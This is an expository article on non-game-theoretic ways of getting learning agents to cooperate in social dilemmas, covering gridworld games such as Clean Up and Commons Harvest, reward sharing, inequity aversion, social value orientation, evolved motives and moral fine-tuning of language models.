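# Non-game-theoretic methods for cooperation among learning agents, and how Melting Pot tests them

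## What is a social dilemma for learning agents, and what counts as a non-game-theoretic approach?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if everyone does. Standard examples are overfishing and an irrigation canal that every farmer uses but none wants to spend a day clearing. Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied such situations for decades. Machine-learning researchers have studied them in simple repeated games since the 1990s, and since about 2017 in small video-game worlds where several programs learn at once. Each program learns by trial and error to collect more reward for itself. When programs learn only this way, groups of them often use up a shared resource or fail to provide a public good, even as every member becomes more skilled.

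Many of the proposed remedies don't use the usual tools of game theory. Designers change what an agent is rewarded for, let agents reward or punish one another or make binding agreements, or give them a way to track who has behaved well. Melting Pot, a suite of gridworld games from Google DeepMind, tests whether the resulting agents still cooperate with partners they have never encountered.

### Several learners in one world

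In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and repeats the cycle. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to pick actions based on what it has observed. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase its return, without being told which action was right.

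When several agents share a world, the next state depends on all of their actions. Because the agents are all learning, the best policy for each one changes whenever the others' policies change. In *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) call this the moving-target problem. The simplest response is to ignore it and use independent learners, each of which trains on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment.

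*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent settings by their rewards. In a team game, all agents share one reward. In a purely competitive game, the rewards sum to zero. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. Social dilemmas are mixed-motive games.

The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov game. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the current actions, and "partially observable" means that each player sees only part of the state, such as the grid squares around it. The game has $N$ players. In state $s$, player $i$ receives an observation $o^i = O(s,i)$ and picks an action $a^i$ with probability $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$, where $\pi^i$ is its policy. The joint action $\vec a = (a^1,\dots,a^N)$ pays player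 $i$ a reward $r^i(s,\vec a)$ and moves the game to a new state, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal T(s,\vec a)$. Each player tries to maximise its own expected discounted return:

$$V^i = \mathbb E\left[\, r^i_0 + \gamma\, r^i_1 + \gamma^2 r^i_2 + \cdots \right]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is the reward that player $i$ receives at step $t$, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At 0.99, a common default, a reward 100 steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away has less than 1 per cent. An agent whose food supply takes hundreds of steps to collapse therefore gives little weight to that loss.

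### The payoffs that make a dilemma

The simplest dilemma has two players who each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe it: $R$ (reward) for mutual cooperation, $P$ (punishment) for mutual defection, $T$ (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and $S$ (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count the game as a social dilemma when the following inequalities hold:

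- $R > P$: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- $R > S$: a cooperator prefers a cooperating partner to a defecting one.
- $2R > T + S$: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- $T > R$ (greed), or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and fear is the worry about being exploited. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both. Chicken involves only greed, because the worst result comes when both players defect. The Stag Hunt involves only fear. With $R=4$, $T=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, a player who trusts its partner to cooperate has no reason to defect, since it gets 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting. Reliably recognising a cooperative partner is therefore enough to solve the Stag Hunt, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma an agent can use the same ability to find partners to exploit.

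With more than two players the payoff table gets unwieldy, so researchers use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It plots the payoff $C(\ell)$ to a player who cooperates and the payoff $D(\ell)$ to a player who defects, both against the number $\ell$ of other players who cooperate.

For example, suppose five agents are beside a dirty river. Each agent that cleans it gives every agent, including itself, 2 apples, but forgoes 4 apples it could have gathered in that time. If $\ell$ other agents clean, an agent's payoff is $C(\ell) = 2(\ell+1) - 4$ if it cleans and $D(\ell) = 2\ell$ if it doesn't.

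| Other agents who clean | Payoff for cleaning | Payoff for free riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |

If all five agents clean, each gets 6 apples, and if none do, each gets 0. A lone free rider among four cleaners gets 8, and a lone cleaner gets −2. Whatever the others do, an agent that stops cleaning gains 2 apples, but the group's total falls by 6.

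Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, give the conditions for a social dilemma with $N$ players. In the notation of the table, full cooperation must beat both full defection, $C(N-1) > D(0)$ (here 6 against 0), and cooperating alone, $C(N-1) > C(0)$ (6 against −2). Defecting must also beat cooperating, $D(\ell) > C(\ell)$, when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). The river example has both. Their list has no counterpart to the two-player condition about taking turns.

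### Why single choices were too thin

Real dilemmas seldom come down to a single choice. A fisher cooperates through many small decisions over a season, with only a partial view of the stock and of the other boats. Leibo and colleagues argued that matrix games leave this out. Real cooperation is a property of a whole course of behaviour, it comes in degrees, and each party can see something of what the other is starting to do before committing itself. They therefore defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with one set of policies labelled cooperative and another labelled defecting, such that the long-run returns from matching these policies against each other satisfy the inequalities above.

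They tested the idea on two games for two players. In Gathering the players collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing, so the only thing to gain from it is a spell alone with the apples. The players were independent deep Q-learners. Each one's network estimates $Q_i(o,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ after observing $o$, and learning shifts the estimate towards what then happens:

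$$Q_i(o,a) \leftarrow Q_i(o,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(o',a') - Q_i(o,a)\right]$$

Here $o'$ is the next observation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for some random moves that become less frequent during training. Neither agent reasons about how the other learns.

After 40 million steps, agents trained with scarce apples and long removals often fired at each other, while those trained with plentiful apples or short removals fired less. Leibo and colleagues then took peaceful policies from worlds with plentiful apples and aggressive ones from worlds with scarce apples, played them against each other, and entered the average returns in a two-by-two table. Most of the tables that met the dilemma conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the prospect of having all the apples. Fear arose because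 two aggressive players take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets none.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The game's payoff tables included cases of Chicken, the Stag Hunt and, as in Gathering, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Larger neural networks made the agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The payoff tables alone would not predict this difference, at least where both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, because they don't show how hard each behaviour is to learn. The proposed explanation is that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone, so extra capacity helps the more difficult behaviour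 in each game.

Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more in both games, so patience alone does not produce cooperation. In Gathering, this is probably because knocking out a rival brings a reward only later, when the agent can collect apples without competition.

These experiments were small, with two players, one learning algorithm and networks of two 32-unit layers, so they are better evidence that such effects exist than of how large the effects are in modern systems. Firing rate is also continuous, so the researchers had to choose the rate at which behavior would be labeled defection.

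### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Later researchers settled on two games for larger groups, one for each classic kind of dilemma. In a public goods dilemma, an individual must make a sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares. In a commons dilemma, the shared resource already exists, and individuals are tempted to take too much of it. The rules below follow Hughes and colleagues, who used five agents, each with a view of 15 by 15 squares.

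Clean Up is the public goods game. Apples worth 1 each grow in a field fed by a separate body of water, where waste keeps accumulating. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and beyond a saturation point they stop growing. Each episode begins just past that point, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. Agents clean with a special beam, but they have to leave the apples to reach the water. Unlike in the simplified river example above, a group that only cleaned would have nobody to pick the apples. Good outcomes require some agents to clean while others eat, or agents to take turns, which raises a question of fairness as well as supply.

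In Commons Harvest, an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, and the chance rises with their number. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, the chance per step is 0.05 with three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An empty spot therefore refills in about 20 steps on average if three or more apples are nearby and about 200 if only one is, while a patch picked clean stays empty until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Agents cooperate by leaving the last apples unpicked, which an observer can easily mistake for idleness.

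Both games also let agents punish each other. The fining beam in this version subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used an earlier commons game with faster regrowth and a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. Differences like these make raw scores from separate papers hard to compare.

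Hughes and colleagues call both games intertemporal because the selfish choice brings an immediate reward and the damage comes later. To check that the games are social dilemmas, they trained agents under constraints, where some could not clean, or could not pick in sparse areas. They then plotted the returns as Schelling diagrams and found that the conditions for a social dilemma held. This establishes the dilemma only for the policies that came out of that training, because nobody can check every policy that a neural network might represent.

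### Four measures of a group

One agent's return does not reliably show how well its group is doing. Perolat and colleagues proposed four group-level measures, which later studies have largely kept. In these measures, $R^i$ is the return of agent $i$ and $T$ is the length of the episode.

- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per step, $\sum_i R^i / T$.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' usual index of income inequality: $E = 1 - \sum_i\sum_j |R^i - R^j| \,/\, (2N\sum_i R^i)$.
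- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that eats everything early scores low.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play at a given step, as opposed to sitting out a time-out.

In the river example, five cleaners share 30 apples with an equality of 1. If one of them free rides, the total drops to 24 and equality to about 0.87. If one agent takes everything, equality falls to 0.2. Equality is also 1 when every agent collects one apple and then starves, so it means little without a measure of efficiency.

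Perolat and colleagues used these measures to track independent deep Q-learners on the commons and saw three phases. For about 900 episodes the agents wandered and ate the apples they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became good at harvesting, and stocks collapsed halfway through each episode. At the low point, the group collected less than half of what it had collected when its members moved at random. After roughly 1,500 episodes the agents began using the time-out beam. The peace measure fell, but efficiency and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their starting level, because several agents were always out of play and fewer were left to harvest. With the beam disabled, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable.

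In a variant where only one of twelve agents could fire, that agent drove the others out of a territory and harvested it sustainably, while the others ruined the rest of the map. Inequality rose on maps where walls and single entrances made it easy to keep other agents out.

The commons survived mostly because agents shot each other, which is hardly cooperation. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes the peace measure as the degree to which policies show defecting behaviour. That description suits Gathering, where agents defect by firing, but it fits the commons game less well, because firing there kept the apples growing.

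### What "non-game-theoretic" leaves out

The label describes how designers build their agents, and it sets two families of methods aside.

One family of methods computes equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, and a designer could in principle compute one and have the agents play it. According to Wong and colleagues, however, equilibrium methods either assume unlimited computing power or have worked only in small gridworlds, and they scale badly with the number of agents. A more basic problem is that the equilibrium may not be cooperative. In the river example, the only equilibrium is that nobody cleans. The Prisoner's Dilemma, if repeated without end, has infinitely many equilibria, good and bad, so the designer needs some other way to choose among them.

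The other family is opponent shaping, in which an agent takes account of how its co-players will learn and steers that learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner changes its policy parameters $\theta^1$ to increase its return $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, treating the other player's parameters $\theta^2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximises $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$, where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the learning step it expects the other player to take next. Since that step depends on $\theta^1$, the agent can choose its behaviour partly to influence what the other player learns. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, pairs of ordinary learners ended at −1.98 per step and pairs of LOLA agents at −1.06,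 mostly by playing tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, it got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54, so shaping favoured the agent that did it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that a successor method frequently exploits its co-players. LOLA also has to know the other player's learning rule and relies on noisy second derivatives, as Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, which applies a later form of shaping to small language models. Research on opponent shaping continues, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies a variant that copes with partial observability and more than two agents.

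Among the remaining methods, Demir and colleagues list intrinsic drives towards fairness or prosocial behaviour, rewards that agents give one another, formal contracts, and learned disapproval of bad conduct. None of these requires solving the game or modelling how other agents learn. There is a separate dispute about whether a method that changes an agent's rewards solves the dilemma or merely replaces it.

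The label "non-game-theoretic" is loose, however. Every study described so far used payoff comparisons to establish that its game was a dilemma, and both Leibo and colleagues and Perolat and colleagues call their procedure empirical game-theoretic analysis. Some of the remedies also draw on game theory. The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, for example, use a utility function that behavioural economists devised for one-shot games.

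Reciprocity is the most obvious example of behavior that fits both game-theoretic and non-game-theoretic approaches. LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat by shaping each other's learning. Lerer and Peysakhovich produced similar behavior without this shaping by training one cooperative and one defecting policy and having the agent switch between them according to how its partner behaved. Foerster and colleagues discuss this work as the closest to their own.

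## What happens when agents are given a stake in each other's rewards?

An independent learner ignores the harm it does to others because that harm isn't part of its own reward. The most direct remedy is to leave the rules of the game alone and add a term to what each agent maximises, so that the agent gains when its partners do well or loses when rewards become unequal. The task's own reward is called the extrinsic reward, and the added term is the intrinsic reward. Researchers have tried several intrinsic rewards, and one that helps agents cooperate in one game often does little in another.

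### Reward sharing in the Stag Hunt

With reward sharing, an agent maximises a weighted average of its own return and its partner's:

$$U_i = s\,R_i + (1-s)\,R_j$$

Here $s$ is the share of its own return that the agent keeps. An agent with $s=1$ is selfish, one with $s=0.5$ gives equal weight to both players' returns, and one with $s=0$ gives weight only to its partner's.

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked whether a designer who controls only one agent, and cares only about how well it does, should still make it prosocial. They chose the Stag Hunt because mutual cooperation is already stable in that game but can be hard to reach. In their version, hunting together pays each player 2, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone brings a bad payoff, which they varied.

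Suppose a lone hunter gets −2. A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability $p$ earns $2p - 2(1-p)$ on average by hunting and 1 by foraging, so it hunts only if $p$ is above 0.75. An agent with $s=0.5$ also counts its partner's reward. Foraging while its partner hunts alone is worth only −0.5 to it, which lowers its threshold to 0.375. Untrained agents act more or less at random, so each agent's partner hunts about half the time. This is above the prosocial agent's threshold but below the selfish agent's, so only the prosocial agent starts to hunt, which makes hunting safer for its partner. For a simple model of learning, Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that enough prosociality in either player makes joint hunting the only stable outcome.

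In their simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent did almost as well as two. Prosocial agents helped less in larger groups. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial could bring the whole group to the good outcome, but a single prosocial agent had little effect when everyone played with everyone. In a game where the least hard-working member sets the group's payoff, coordination stayed poor even with five prosocial agents.

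Results in small gridworlds depended on what agents were likely to find while exploring. In one game, a young plant gives a reward of 1 to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 to both players. Making one agent prosocial helped, because random wandering often leads to mature plants and an agent easily learns to wait if its partner waits. In a gridworld Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent, making one agent prosocial made little difference. Two agents moving at random seldom reach the stag together, so even the prosocial one learned to avoid the stag.

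### How much sharing a Prisoner's Dilemma needs

The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder because a selfish player gains by defecting even against a partner that is certain to cooperate. In this example, the payoffs are 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The table shows each outcome's value to a player under reward sharing and under a guilt motive explained in the next part.

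| Own move, partner's move | Payoff | With reward sharing | With guilt of weight $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | $5(1-s)$ | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | $5s$ | $5-5\beta$ |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let $s$ be the share of its own reward that each agent keeps. Against a cooperator, a reward-sharing agent does at least as well by cooperating if $3 \ge 5s$, which means keeping at most 60 per cent. Against a defector, the condition is $5(1-s) \ge 1$, or at most 80 per cent. Cooperation is dominant, meaning best whatever the partner does, once each agent keeps 60 per cent or less. Between 60 and 80 per cent the game becomes Chicken, where each player wants to defect if the other cooperates and cooperate if the other defects. Mutual cooperation requires both players to share. If only one does, its selfish partner still defects and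 collects 5, which is the exploitation that Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of outside the Stag Hunt.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses this threshold to measure how severe a dilemma is. The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that all agents can keep while making the best outcome for the group a dominant choice. For the game above, it is 0.6. A more general version lets each player transfer a different amount to each other player, which can resolve some dilemmas with less reward transferred.

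With $N$ players, each agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. In the river example of the previous section, an agent that cleans has a net loss of 2 apples and gives 2 to each of the four others. After sharing, its reward changes by $-2s + 2(1-s)$, so cleaning doesn't lower its reward if $s$ is at most 0.5. This threshold stays at 0.5 in a larger group if each cleaner still provides 2 apples for every member. If each cleaner instead provides a fixed total of 10 apples, ten agents get 1 apple each and the threshold drops to 0.25. Willis and colleagues found the same contrast in their own games, some of which became no harder with more players, while others required agents to share almost everything. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the threshold to games played over many steps, where it lies between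 $1/N$ and 1. At $1/N$, every agent in effect maximises the group's total reward.

Willis and colleagues intend these transfers as an agreement between selfish agents, who commit to it before play because each expects to end up better off. They object that intrinsic rewards are often created out of nothing and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt them. This is close to the objection that such methods change the game. The math for $s$ is the same whether agents share rewards out of concern for each other or under a contract.

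### The cost of a common reward

Sharing all rewards would satisfy any such threshold, but it makes learning harder. Du and colleagues explain that when a team receives a single reward, an agent can't tell whose action earned it. In a group of five, four fifths of an equally shared reward comes from the others, whatever the agent did. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that prosocial rewards vary more between episodes, which slows learning when an agent has little influence on its partners' payoffs.

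In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents on their average reward in a version of Clean Up where the cleaning beam fails half the time. In all ten runs, one agent did all the cleaning and the other did none, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Sharing rewards still raised the pair's reward per step to 0.18, from 0.12 for selfish pairs.

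This gives a practical reason to care about the minimum transfer, since an agent that keeps more of its own reward has a clearer signal to learn from. The thresholds describe only incentives, so a game can meet its threshold and still be too hard for a particular algorithm to learn.

### Guilt, envy and the timing of rewards

Inequity aversion makes an agent dislike differences between its own reward and others' rewards. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

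$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The term with weight $\alpha$ penalises the agent for getting less reward than others, and the term with weight $\beta$ penalises it for getting more. Hughes and colleagues treat them as simple models of envy and guilt.

The last column of the table above shows the effect of guilt in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Exploiting a cooperator yields $5-5\beta$, which is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation once $\beta$ is at least 0.4. Mutual defection stays stable at any $\beta$, because two agents with 1 each feel no guilt, and one that switched to cooperation would get 0. Above 0.4, guilt therefore turns the game into a Stag Hunt. With $\beta = 0.6$, an agent cooperates if it thinks its partner is more than 50 per cent likely to do so, and with $\beta = 1$ the threshold falls to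 25 per cent. Envy on its own makes cooperation less attractive, because it lowers the exploited cooperator's payoff from 0 to $-5\alpha$. It can help only if the agent has some way to reduce the defector's reward.

In a game with many steps, players eat their apples at different moments, and comparing rewards step by step would penalise an agent every time it ate. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

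$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how quickly old rewards fade. These totals replace the raw rewards in the envy and guilt terms. A search over weights gave the best results at $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. This guilt weight is much smaller than the 0.4 in the matrix game, but it applies over many steps because an apple stays in the total for a long time. If the total fades by 2.5 per cent per step, a lead of one apple over everyone else reduces the agent's reward by a total of about $0.05 \times 40 = 2$ before discounting.

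Guilt and envy each helped mainly in a different game. In Clean Up, when all five agents in a group felt guilt, two of them learned to clean consistently and the group earned a large return. Envy brought no such gain there. In Commons Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a great deal, even when only one agent in five had it, because the envious agent fined those who took too much.

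Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents learn from each signal. In Clean Up, cleaning produces apples for others, so it is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt. A fine may discourage free riding, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Commons Harvest, cooperation means leaving apples alone, and the effect on others' rewards depends on the constantly changing layout of apples. Guilt is therefore a noisy signal of when to hold back, while a fine penalizes the greedy agent where and when it takes too much. Guilt can sustain cooperation once several agents cooperate, as in the Stag Hunt version of the worked example, and Hughes and colleagues argue that several agents cooperate early in training in Clean Up but not in Commons Harvest.

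Delaying the intrinsic reward removed the benefit. This complicates the complaint about credit assignment, because social rewards can make it harder to tell which agent caused a result but easier to tell when the damage was done. An agent that strips a patch of apples normally loses reward hundreds of steps later, whereas guilt or a fine lowers its reward almost at once.

However, the group with envious agents lost much of its harvest to the fines. Guilt avoids that waste, but it works only if nearly all the agents have it, because selfish partners can exploit guilty ones. This is a serious weakness if the partners are strangers. Both motives also require information that the games do not provide. An agent normally sees only the squares around it, so Hughes and colleagues let every agent see every player's running total at each step.

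### A target ratio and mixed populations

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person likes to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle. If $r_i$ is the agent's reward and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others, then

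$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta\right|$$

At an angle of 0°, the agent gets all the reward; at 45°, it gets as much as the others do on average; and at 90°, the others get all of it. The weight $w$ sets how large the agent's penalty is for missing its target. As with inequity aversion, the agents compare smoothed rewards.

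McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play either Clean Up or HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest with separate patches of apples. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while the targets in a mixed population varied around a mean with a standard deviation of roughly 6° to 11°. The table gives some of the average group returns at the end of training.

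| Population | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Agents with a target of 45° achieved almost nothing in Clean Up, probably because a group in which everybody does equally badly already has equal rewards. Mutual defection is stable under guilt for the same reason. Altruists did far better, though a few of them collected most of the rewards. A whole group cannot meet a target of 90°, because every member would have to receive nothing while the others are well off. McKee and colleagues also describe uniform populations in which some agents do all the cleaning, no matter who they are playing with.

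The most striking result, 1,939 for a mixed population, is weak evidence that diversity itself helps. The comparison has no uniform population at 75°, so the gain over altruists could come from a less extreme target. At 45°, where both kinds of population exist, mixing made almost no difference in Clean Up, and its modest effect in HarvestPatch was well within the spread between runs. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned more than any mixed population. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) still described the link between mixed preferences and success with new partners as under-explored.

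McKee and colleagues also had to tune the weight $w$ for each game. They chose 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Clean Up after comparing the returns of uniform altruists, so the tuning did not favour the mixed populations. However, they had to test the motive in each game before using it.

### Evolving the motive

Instead of choosing a formula and weights, a designer can let selection find them. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, built agents from two neural networks. The policy network picks actions and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward network is tiny, with two hidden units, and turns the recent rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward:

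$$u_i = \mathbf v^{\top}\sigma\left(\mathbf W^{\top}\mathbf f_i + \mathbf b\right)$$

Here $\mathbf f_i$ lists the players' fading reward totals, with the agent's own total first, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. The weights $\mathbf W$, $\mathbf v$ and $\mathbf b$ change through evolution rather than learning, as do the learning rate and a setting that controls exploration. Better-scoring versions replace worse ones, and small random changes introduce new ones. A successor can also inherit policy weights, which carry over what its predecessor learned.

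In the basic set-up each agent has its own reward network, and selection favours agents with high extrinsic returns. Wang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. Assortative matching ranks agents by how cooperative they have been and groups those with similar ranks. In the other alternative, all five players in an episode share one reward network, drawn from a separate population. Selection of each policy still depends on its own return, but selection of the reward network depends on the group's total.

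| Matching | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 in Clean Up, 400 in Commons Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | No better in Clean Up, moderately better in Commons Harvest |
| Assortative | None | No improvement |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high |
| Random | Shared by the group | About as high as with assortative matching |

Evolutionary theory predicts the failure under random matching. An agent whose reward network makes it clean helps the others in its group, earns less than they do, and is selected against. Assortative matching protects such agents because their partners clean too, but it depends on a reliable measure of cooperativeness. The experimenters computed this from each agent's cleaning time in Clean Up and from how far its return fell below the group's average in Commons Harvest. Outside the experiments, agents would have to signal their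 own cooperativeness and could cheat.

Shared reward networks don't need that signal, and they matched the hand-tuned inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. But they need a central process that gives all players the same motive and selects it for the good of the group. In effect, the designer builds altruism into the selection rule instead of the reward formula.

The evolved networks also differed between games, which is relevant to the complaint that motives need tuning for each task. In Clean Up, a simple network that roughly treated other agents' rewards as rewarding was enough. In Commons Harvest, the two output weights grew large with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues read as a way to keep others from taking too many apples. Hughes and colleagues had already found that different motives suit the two games, so the need for tuning seems to come from the games and not just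 from poor hand-set formulas. Evolution automates the search for a motive, but a motive evolved in one game may not work in another. It also doesn't solve the information problem, since these agents have perfect knowledge of one another's rewards.

### Altruism with fairness, and agents that are not alike

Pure altruism can produce martyrs, and pure fairness can leave everyone equally poor. Wei and colleagues combined the two in one formula. For two agents with positive returns it is

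$$U_i = \left(a R_i^{\rho} + (1-a) R_j^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $a$ is the weight on the agent's own return, and a lower $\rho$ makes unequal outcomes less attractive. The Clean Up experiments used $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$. Suppose two agents can share 8 apples. With $\rho = 1$, which is plain reward sharing, an agent with $a = 0.3$ values an even split at 4 and giving everything to its partner at 5.6, so it prefers to give everything away. With $\rho = 0.2$, it still values the even split at 4, but values giving everything away at only about 1.3 and keeping everything at almost nothing.

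In the version of Clean Up with the unreliable beam, both agents cleaned in 9 of 10 runs with the combined motive, compared with 2 of 10 with inequity aversion. The group's reward per step was 0.31 with the combined motive, 0.14 with inequity aversion, and 0.18 when agents were trained on their average reward. With a reliable beam the advantage over inequity aversion was smaller, with both agents cleaning in 6 of 10 runs compared with 3 of 10. In Commons Harvest, agents with the combined motive earned 0.72 per step and those with inequity aversion earned 0.43, but each method was run with only one random seed. Wei and colleagues again chose the weights by a search in each game.

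Two-player Clean Up is also a milder dilemma than the usual game. Even selfish pairs settled on one cleaner and one free rider in every run, which suggests that cleaning benefited the agent that did it. In experiments by McKee and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, selfish groups of five earned about zero reward. The 9 out of 10 result therefore shows that the motive can get two agents to share the work, but it is weaker evidence that the motive can get a larger group to start cleaning.

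Every motive described so far also depends on the agents being alike, so that a difference in rewards reflects a difference in behaviour. Demir and colleagues show how this can fail, using a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. A cooperator that compares raw outcomes would feel guilty towards the partner that has just exploited it.

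Their main correction places each agent's fading total $e_i$ within the range that the agent has experienced so far. If $m_i$ is the lowest value of that total to date and $M_i$ the highest, the agents compare

$$\frac{e_i - m_i}{M_i - m_i}$$

which runs from 0 at the agent's worst to 1 at its best. In the prison example, mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both players and exploiting a cooperator scores 1 for either. A second change gives agents with more influence on the environment a larger weight on their social motive. A third deals with the information problem. Each agent can tell how well the agents within its view are doing, and it gets estimates for the rest from those neighbours.

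Demir and colleagues tested this with ten agents in Commons Harvest, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners were penalised so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With social value orientation, the low earners aimed their time-out beams at the high earners because this narrowed the gap. The corrected versions removed this targeting, and both groups harvested more sustainably. The changes also sped up cooperation in Coins, a two-player game in which collecting any coin earns a reward, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses more than the collector gains. In this test, the penalty for having a coin taken was −3 for the high earner and −1 for the low earner.

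The local version performed about as well as methods with full information, which weakens the objection that such motives require seeing everyone's rewards. The objection still partly holds, because each agent has to read its neighbours' success correctly and those neighbours have to pass on honest estimates. Someone also has to set the weights for more influential agents by hand.

### Moral rewards for language models

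Designers can also use this approach with language models, building in a motive by fine-tuning (training an existing model further). Tennant and colleagues (2024) did this with several reward functions in game-theoretic scenarios. According to *MoralReason* (2025), these included utilitarian rewards, which judge an action by the total welfare it produces, and deontological rewards, which judge it by whether it follows a rule. The trained model applied its moral framework to other games. *MoralReason* objects that those games closely resembled the training games and that training took many steps, so the result is weak evidence of general moral behaviour. It also objects that the method rewards the final choice and not the reasoning behind it, which makes it hard to tell why the model cooperated.

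*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computes the best choices for two kinds of player in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tunes OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate them. One kind is purely selfish, and the other follows a model from behavioural economics called *homo moralis*, which gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The training data came from this one game, with fixed assumptions about how other players behave.

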